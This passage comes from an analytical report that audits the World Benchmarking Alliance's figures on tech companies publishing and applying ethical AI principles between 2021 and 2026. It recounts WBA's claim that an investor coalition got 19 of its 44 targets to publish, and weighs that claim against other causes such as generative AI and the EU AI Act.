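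By September 2023, 52 companies had principles, but only 24 clearly committed to them. WBA refers readers to its 2021 scoring guidelines for the wording that counts as a commitment, which suggests that it applied the same test in both years. If so, the share of companies that passed went from 13% (20 of 150) to 12% (24 of 200), and companies made much less progress on commitment than on publication. The investors had asked for a disclosed commitment in 2022.

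The 2021 figure of 15 is also doubtful. If 33 of the 150 companies had principles and only 15 of those were among the original 100, then 18 of the 50 newer companies had them, more than twice the rate among the original group. The figure of 15 fits better with the stricter count of 20, so some of the doubling from 15 to 30 may come from a looser test.

The most recent figures don't add up either. WBA counted 71 companies in September 2024 and nine new publishers in 2025, which should make 80, not 77. A rule change probably explains the gap. According to the research guidance on WikiRate, a platform that hosts the benchmark's data, a company now has to write its own principles. Adopting an international framework no longer counts, and neither does a statement in an annual or sustainability report.

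WBA's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) reports that 66 of the 71 companies had written their own principles. Adding the nine gives 75. WBA also knew of a few companies that planned to publish before the end of 2024, and two of those would bring the total to 77. WBA hasn't published a reconciliation, so this is only a plausible guess. Under the old rules, growth since 2024 would probably look a little stronger.

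### Companies disclosed less about practice

Companies were much further behind on the requests that the investors added in 2024:

| Disclosure | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles include human rights | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| Explains how it applies its principles | 8 | 29 | Not reported separately |
| Has an AI ethics committee or similar body | 19 | 41 | Not reported separately |
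| Explains its AI governance | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 24 |
| Carries out human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 |

The biggest improvement was in the number of companies explaining how they apply their principles, which rose from 8 to 29 in a year. WBA cautioned that some of the new committees might exist only on paper. Nineteen more companies had principles in 2024 than in 2023, but only seven more had principles that mentioned human rights. Among companies with principles, the share that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%, and it was still 53% in January 2026.

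WBA made the test for HRIAs much harder, so the drop from 16 to none does not mean that companies stopped doing them. Under the new guidance on WikiRate, a company must describe what the assessment covers, identify the people affected and the risks to their rights, consult stakeholders, and keep monitoring the effects throughout the system's life. General human rights due diligence isn't enough. WBA said only Microsoft's assessment of technology licensed to law enforcement came close to meeting this standard.

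No company has shown publicly that it does everything the investors now ask, though some have done part of it. Even companies that reported assessments rarely disclosed their scope or results. WBA said in 2024 that a lack of clear guidelines for human rights impact assessments of AI was a major obstacle, which makes the finding of zero companies a little less damning. WBA's *AI governance at a crossroads* repeated the finding in July 2026 without reporting a new assessment.

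Companies made more progress on outside standards. In 2021, fewer than 10% of the companies in the benchmark had committed to international standards for ethical AI, according to Tech Monitor. By January 2026, 38 of the 200 companies (19%) had committed to a regional or international framework. The two tests are worded differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Did 19 of the 44 targets publish principles?

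WBA argues that the coalition helped cause the growth in published principles. It points out that publication sped up after the coalition formed, and that the companies investors approached were often the ones that published. Some companies also told WBA privately that pressure from the coalition had started or accelerated their work. WBA doesn't name these companies or say how many there were.

According to WBA's 2025 report, 19 of the 44 targeted companies published their first AI principles during the first phase. PRI gave the same figure on its award page.

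The number 19 had appeared earlier, in WBA's 2023 report, as the increase from 33 to 52 companies across the whole benchmark. Those 19 were 14 companies from the 2021 benchmark and five that WBA first assessed in 2023 (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic). In the same report, WBA describes the 44 targets as part of the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark. That rules out the five newcomers, so at most 14 of the 19 were targets.

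WBA also dates the principles of four of the newcomers, all except Panasonic, to 2021. Those principles were new to the benchmark but older than the coalition. The dates for all 52 companies show a similar problem with the timing:

| Year of adoption | Companies |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 11 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 14 |
| 2022 | 12 |
| 2023, to 5 September | 5 |

More companies adopted AI principles in 2021, before the coalition existed, than in any other year. Only 17 did so in 2022 or 2023. Of these, 11 are on WBA's 2025 list of companies that investors approached: Alibaba, Baidu, eBay, Infineon, KPN, Nokia, Palantir, SoftBank, Spark, Twilio and Verizon. The other six (Cisco, Dell, Naspers, Panasonic, Xiaomi and Yandex) are not.

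Some of the 11 companies may have published their principles before anyone contacted them. WBA began writing to companies in August 2022, according to AIwire, and WBA gives no month for most of the companies dated 2022. It does say that SoftBank and Spark published after taking part in the coalition's launch. Together with the five listed companies that adopted principles in 2023, that makes seven companies that clearly acted after WBA began writing to companies.

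| Way of counting | Companies | Share of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| WBA's claim | 19 | 43% |
| Without companies missing from the 2021 benchmark | 14 | 32% |
| On the 2025 list, with principles dated 2022 or 2023 | 11 | 25% |
| On the 2025 list and clearly later than the launch | 7 | 16% |

The recount could be too high or too low. Because the 2025 list has gaps, Cisco or Dell may have been a target, and investors may have approached some of the 11 only in the second phase, after those companies had published their principles. The dates also show when companies adopted their principles, and a company can adopt principles internally before publishing them.

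The data also stop in September 2023. The first phase ended then according to PRI's page, but according to WBA's 2025 report it lasted a year and a half, until early 2024. A few more targets could have published in those months, but it would be quite a coincidence if they brought the total back to exactly 19. WBA could settle the question by naming the companies.

### Approached companies published more often

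WBA is right that the companies the coalition approached were more likely to publish AI principles. According to WBA's dates, 58 of the 77 companies on the 2025 list and 107 of the other 123 companies in the benchmark had no principles at the end of 2021. By September 2023, 11 of the 58 (19%) had adopted principles, compared with 6 of the 107 (6%).

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investors probably favoured companies likely to listen, and those companies may also have been the most likely to publish anyway. Many of the companies the investors did not approach had received WBA's letter, so the comparison also doesn't show what would have happened without any campaign.

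The nine companies that first published principles in 2025 offer a later test, because most of the second phase's dialogues were due to start in 2024. Six of the nine were on the coalition's list:

| Company | On the coalition's list? | Answered investors? |
|---|---|---|
| HCL | Yes | Yes |
| Logitech | Yes | Yes |
| ServiceNow | Yes | Yes |
| Tele2 | Yes | Yes |
| Analog Devices | Yes | No |
| MTN | Yes | No |
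| Digital Realty Trust | No | Not applicable |
| e& | No | Not applicable |
| Kyocera | No | Not applicable |

In September 2023, 47 companies on the list and 101 others still had no principles. Six of the 47 (13%) and three of the 101 (3%) published principles in 2025. The true rates for 2025 are somewhat higher because companies that published in 2024 should be excluded from both totals, but WBA's published figures don't show which group those companies belonged to.

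With only nine companies, small changes affect the rates a lot. If two of the six had been off the list, the rates would have been about 9% and 5%. Analog Devices and MTN could easily have been those two, since neither had ever answered the investors. A company can act on a letter without replying to it, and MTN did deal with WBA's researchers, so the coalition may still have influenced them, though there is no particular reason to think it did.

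The clear failures include ASML, Oracle, SK Hynix, TSMC, Spotify and Uber, which were all on the list and still had no public principles in January 2026. ASML, SK Hynix, TSMC and Uber had answered the investors. WBA's examples of recent progress, NEC and LG Electronics, also provide little evidence of the coalition's influence, because neither company is on the list. WBA praised NEC for making AI that respects human rights its top sustainability priority, and LG Electronics for publishing a report on AI accountability.

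Individual dialogues are better evidence that the coalition caused changes than any of these counts. The clearest example is probably Amundi's success with a North American chip company, though the investors' effect on what the company disclosed is clearer than their effect on how it behaved.

### Other reasons to publish

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the coalition's launch. Dozens of companies then added generative AI to their products, and customers, regulators and journalists began asking how they controlled it. The largest recorded rise in the number of companies with published principles, from 52 to 71, came between September 2023 and September 2024. The coalition was active throughout the generative AI boom of that period, so the counts alone can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

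New laws gave companies another reason to change. The European Parliament agreed its position on the EU's AI Act in June 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. A company that expected to have to assess its high-risk systems had good reason to write rules and set up a committee, whatever its shareholders wanted. China introduced rules for generative AI in 2023, the same year that Baidu, one of the seven clear cases in the recount, adopted its principles.

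The telecom operators' example suggests that regulation or imitation can lead companies to adopt AI principles without a coalition. Of the 21 companies whose principles date from 2020 or earlier, 12 are telecom operators. Some, including Orange and Telenor, adopted the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. Lourdes Montenegro, who led WBA's digital work at the time, told Tech Monitor that heavy regulation was one reason telecom operators scored high in the 2021 benchmark, though those scores cover much more than AI.

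Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now told Tech Monitor that companies might ignore a human rights organisation but would care if their peers did better on a benchmark. If she is right, some of the credit for any changes belongs to WBA's rankings, which would exist without the investor coalition.

The slowdown in 2025 also suggests that factors outside the coalition matter. The coalition had more investors and more target companies than in its first phase, yet the number of companies publishing for the first time fell from 19 in 2024 to nine. In its 2025 report, WBA warned that weaker regulation in the United States and the EU could ease the pressure on companies. But the most willing companies may already have published, and the investors had turned their attention to practice.

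These causes probably worked together. An investor can use a coming law or a competitor's policy to persuade a hesitant company, and a manager who already wants to publish can use the investor's letter to win an internal argument. The coalition could have tested its own effect by choosing at random which of the 130 companies to approach first, but that would have meant ignoring its members' preferences.

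Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers a much wider group of companies than WBA's benchmark. Only 13% of the 2,972 companies said that they align their strategy with a formal AI governance framework, compared with 19% in the benchmark, according to a summary in Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*. But a single year's figure can't show whether companies that no coalition approached were improving just as fast.

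### Research on engagement and AI principles

Research on other campaigns gives some reason to think the coalition's method can work. In *Coordinated Engagements* (2021), Dimson, Karakaş and Li studied joint investor campaigns on environmental and social issues. They found that combining a lead investor with supporting investors, as the coalition does, was effective in achieving the campaigns' goals. Success was more likely when the lead investor came from the target's own country and when the group was influential. Investors chose the targets in these campaigns too, so the study has some of the same difficulty separating influence from selection.

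Evidence on whether written principles change behaviour is less encouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing. This instruction made no observable difference to their decisions.

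That experiment tested individuals answering hypothetical questions, whereas a company can make its principles more effective by training staff, reviewing products and letting a committee stop a project. The result is still a good reason to treat the 77 published documents only as evidence of disclosure, and to give more weight to the 24 companies that explain how they govern AI.
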